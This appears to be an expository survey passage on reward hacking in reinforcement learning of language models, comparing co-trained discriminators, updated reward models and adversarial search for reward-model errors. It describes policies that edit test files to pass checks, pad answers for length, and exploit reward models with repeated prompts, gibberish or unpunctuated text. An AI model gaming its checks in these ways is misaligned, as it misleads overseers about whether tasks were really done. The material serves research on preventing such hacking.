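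Suppose the reward model scores an answer that opens with a compliment at 6 and a better, plainer answer at 2. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the plain answer only a 1.8% chance of being preferred. If a labeller prefers it, the gradient pushes the two scores towards the correct order with a strength of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The correction is therefore strongest where the reward model most overrates the worse answer, but only if the exploit appears among the sampled completions. Policy gradients also reinforce only sampled completions, so any exploit that training reinforces can also reach the labellers.

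The correction can come from three sources:

- People can compare the policy's latest answers. Their judgements are closest to what developers want, but they are slow and expensive.
- A discriminator can compare the answers with reference texts. This needs no new judgements, but it measures resemblance instead of quality.
- Rules or verifiers, which are programs that check answers, can label completions immediately, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

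### A discriminator as the whole reward

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to distil GPT-5-Chat from its text, without access to its token probabilities. They call the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

The student is the policy. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a scalar head, so it has the same structure as a reward model. It also trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer $y_t$ as better than the student's answer $y_s$:

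$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_t) - D(x,y_s)\big)$$

The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO trains it to raise the discriminator's score. The discriminator then trains on the same answers.

With an ideal discriminator, this loss gives the same logit reward as GAN training, apart from a per-prompt constant that GRPO's baseline removes. The score differences therefore shrink as the student approaches the teacher, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the differences that remain, so the updates don't shrink in the same way.

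Chi and colleagues trained for three passes over 200,000 prompts from real chats. In the first pass, the student learned from the teacher's answers by supervised training while the discriminator warmed up on the same data. The other two passes were adversarial. GPT-4o then scored the answers to 500 held-out prompts against its own reference answers, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Supervised training only | GAD |
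|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also improved all five students on three other sets of prompts, where supervised training barely helped the Qwen models and sometimes made them worse. In nearly all the human comparisons, GAD's answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30%.

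The most important experiment compared the co-trained discriminator with a frozen one. Chi and colleagues gave a student one pass of supervised training, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward by writing excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens. It had written about 600,000 answers by then, at 256 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable to the end. The paper describes this as thousands of steps, but its settings give about 2,400, of which about 1,600 were adversarial.

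Answer length may explain the difference. After supervised training, the Qwen students' answers were slightly shorter than the teacher's (320 tokens against 329 for the 7B model), so a frozen discriminator could have learned to reward length. Once the student's answers became longer than the teacher's, a co-trained discriminator would learn to penalize length. But this correction was incomplete, since the 7B student's answers still averaged 414 tokens after GAD and the 14B student's 439. Some of the improvement in GPT-4o's scores may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable lengths, which makes the results look somewhat better.

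GAD also depends on keeping the two networks evenly matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly lower than with supervised training alone. A discriminator twice the student's size didn't help. Distilling the 14B student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

### Updates alongside a task reward

A discriminator can instead supplement a reward that measures success at the task. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two in a method called VARL:

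$$R(x,y) = v(x,y)\,D(x,y)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations. The reward is zero for any answer that fails the check, however natural it looks, and small for a passing answer that the discriminator classifies as the policy's.

This was tested on an arithmetic puzzle with a loophole. The policy was supposed to return a solution file and an unchanged test file, but it could also pass by editing the tests. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the same hack.

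Suppose that every passing answer is either a hack or an honest solution, that 10% of the demonstrations are hacks, and that the discriminator is ideal. If half of the policy's passing answers are hacks, a hack scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest solution scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. If only 5% are hacks, a hack scores 0.67 and an honest solution scores 0.49. The discriminator therefore gives hacks a lower score than honest solutions only when hacks are more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. In the experiment, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to nearly zero, below the 10% in the demonstrations, possibly because the policy's hacks looked different from o4-mini's and were therefore easier to recognise.

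In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody that it couldn't see in advance. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy learned to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers added $-\log(1-D)$ to the reward, where $D$ is a discriminator's probability that the chords came from a real song. This reduced the reward for repetitive chords, which are easy to tell from real music.

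Rules can also supply labels for updating the reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. About 96% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, but it accepts only 63% of correct answers because it can't parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore uses only the accepted answers as labels. For each question, it picks one of the policy's accepted solutions and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. It then trains the reward model to prefer the original. The policy still trains on the reward model's scores, so it can be rewarded for correct answers that the checker can't parse.

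*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring head. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the head to prefer the higher-scoring one. It uses no new outside information. Most of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the added computation low.

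| Method and measure | Starting model | Without updates to a scorer | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper: average accuracy on five maths benchmarks | 54.9% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| VARL: answers that pass only by hacking | not given | over 96% | 1% |
| Live music: effective number of distinct chord patterns | 29.5 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| R2M: win rate of Reddit summaries | 42.3% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The Cooper result shows that a frozen reward model can fail badly even when its accuracy is high. Hong and colleagues give the frozen model's average as 38.9%, but the five scores they list average 29.2%. The reward model was about 89% accurate on a benchmark before training, and updating it hardly changed that figure, so a developer couldn't have predicted from the benchmark that freezing it would fail so badly.

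However, training on Math-Verify's verdicts alone reached 57.5%, only half a point less than Cooper. It is also unclear why Cooper's updates prevent hacking, since the wrong answers they use are edited copies of correct ones and may never include the policy's exploits. The correct examples may track the policy's style as it changes, making the reward model less likely to favour anything else.

The VARL result is the strongest evidence that a discriminator can reduce hacking when a KL penalty doesn't. Damani and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, including zero, and the policy hacked more than 96% of the time with each. A hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an ordinary one, so the KL divergence can stay small. VARL also raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result mattered, because if the two are added, a hack keeps the full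 point for passing even after the discriminator detects it.

In the music experiment, the added discriminator restored most of the variety lost in reinforcement learning and slightly improved harmony, from 0.476 to 0.497 on a measure of how often the melody note belongs to the chord. In live sessions, 12 experienced musicians rated the system as faster to adapt and easier to control than an earlier one without a discriminator. But when Wu and colleagues removed a set of fixed rules from the reward, the policy learned to produce invalid chord sequences even with the discriminator.

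A more basic weakness of R2M is that if the reward model gives an exploit the highest score in its group, the next update raises that score further. Updating only the scoring head in this way, without the policy's activations, lowered the summarisation win rate to 66.9%, from 75.3% with a frozen reward model. The activations evidently contain useful information, because adding them raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Huang and colleagues show that R2M improves ordinary training, but they do not show that it can correct a high score given to an exploit.

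### How co-training can still fail

A discriminator can miss a loss of quality even if it keeps training on new samples. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator by backpropagating through a reward model. When the reward model was frozen, the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 68% to 28% in 1,000 steps while the reward rose.

The reward model was then updated on the generator's latest videos. Motion improved at first, reaching 90% after 300 steps, but had fallen to 19% by step 750. The generator was producing almost static videos, which scored well on measures of consistency between frames because hardly anything changed.

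A discriminator trained only to tell real videos from generated ones learns to judge whether a video looks real, and a dull or badly shot video can look real. Su and colleagues therefore also trained their reward model to prefer good real videos to bad ones. They changed the generator's objective so that it stops pushing a video's score up once the score matches that of a real video for the same prompt. Other terms in the objective keep the generator close to real footage. With all these changes, 87% of the generated videos had substantial motion at step 600.

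The overall improvement is less certain. In the main results, the trained generator averages 84.1 over six measures of video quality, compared with 81.4 for the original. But an appendix lists two runs with the same generator objective that average only 81.0 and 81.4. Image quality also fell in every run with this objective.

Training may not stabilise even when a discriminator keeps correcting the policy. In story writing, Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator reading the full text relied heavily on length. When the policy's stories were too long, the discriminator scored shorter ones higher, and when they became too short, it scored longer ones higher, so story length swung back and forth. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier, but a discriminator that sees only summaries can't detect exploits they leave out.

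Forgetting in the reward model can cause a slower cycle. Once the policy stops using an exploit, new training data no longer contains examples of it. A reward model trained only on recent samples may then stop penalizing the exploit, and the policy can learn it again. Keeping old examples in the training data reduces this risk, but the dataset grows and retraining takes more compute.

The changing reward also makes the policy harder to train, because advantages computed from old scores may be wrong after a reward model update, and PPO's value network has to keep relearning what to predict. A discriminator that improves too quickly leaves the policy little to learn from, as in early text GANs. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator at fixed intervals for the first 200 steps, and after that only when the policy's recent adversarial reward averaged more than 1.0, which corresponds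 to the discriminator rating the policy's music as about 63% likely to be real. They updated the discriminator only 67 times in 1,000 policy updates.

Reference data can also limit improvement, because a discriminator penalises answers that are consistently better than the references. GAD's 14B student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but its longer answers may explain that. VARL reduces this limitation by requiring a correct answer first, so the policy can solve more problems than the demonstrations do while keeping their style. In story writing, the check was whether a language model preferred the policy's story to a human one. The policy trained without the discriminator won slightly more often than the one trained with it, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

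A stable score is therefore weak evidence that co-training has worked. If the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's answers from the references, the answers may be equally good, or the discriminator may be failing to detect the feature that makes the policy's answers worse. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of quality.

### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

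Developers can also look for exploits in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that trains a separate policy only to find the reward model's errors.

The search uses two reward models and rewards answers on which they disagree. If the target model's score $r_1$ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the searching policy earns

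$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

where $r_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is around 10. An answer that the models score 2 and −1 earns 12, while an answer that both score 2 earns −18. Answers that the target model scores below the threshold earn less than any that pass it.

The searching policy, trained with RLOO, found strange exploits in three leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and a 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the reward model had wrongly preferred the exploit in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. Policy gradients can therefore find unnatural text, as well as fluent exploits, if the reward favours it strongly enough.

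Each successful exploit becomes the rejected answer in a new training pair, with an ordinary, fairly high-scoring answer as the preferred one. This needs no human labels. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another.

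Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In the test with a gold reward model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole process took 672 A100 hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

Like an ensemble, the method can't find an error that both reward models share. The experiments also show that disagreement is of limited use as a penalty during ordinary training. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 among the exploits but only −0.05 among answers from the starting policy. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of an extreme error but barely helps determine which of two normal answers is better.

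### Does repeated human feedback make robustness unnecessary?

Soon after direct preference optimisation appeared, participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether developers need reward models that resist exploitation. One side argued that a reward model only has to judge the current policy's outputs accurately. They said that any reward model fails under enough optimisation, but each batch of human labels allows a little more optimisation to be done safely. The policy is the final product, so errors in the reward model don't matter if the policy never exploits them. On this view, a less robust reward model needs more frequent labels.

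The other side accepted this in principle but thought the method might need too many labels to be practical. If the reward model generalises well, correcting a few exploits also fixes many related ones. If it doesn't, people may have to label most exploits separately, and might as well reward the policy directly. Deliberate adversarial training had improved other models but left them vulnerable, so there was little reason to expect better from repeated feedback, which is adversarial training by accident. The labelling problem would also grow if reinforcement learning had to teach new abilities instead of bringing out existing ones, because that takes many more steps.

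Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether temporary reward hacking is dangerous. Critics worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, could establish a habit that later corrections would teach the policy to hide. Defenders expected most reward hacking to show up early as poor performance, which companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix. Defenders also suggested that direct preference optimisation might avoid the problem, but it can over-optimise too.

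The evidence supports part of each position. When Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained the reward model, the benefit levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The frozen discriminator in GAD failed within about 300 steps, so people would sometimes have to supply labels very quickly. Adv-RM stopped one kind of search with only about 1,000 extra pairs, which suggests a reward model can generalise from a modest number of corrections. But none of these experiments measured how the number of labels needed grows as policies become more capable.

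One of the critics suggested that when people find an exploit, developers should correct the reward model, return the policy to its last good checkpoint, and train it again, so that the policy doesn't keep behaviour it learned from undeserved rewards. Wolf and colleagues tested a stronger version that restarts from the original policy in every round. They found it the most robust option, although it left less room for optimisation. It also requires repeating the policy's training each time.
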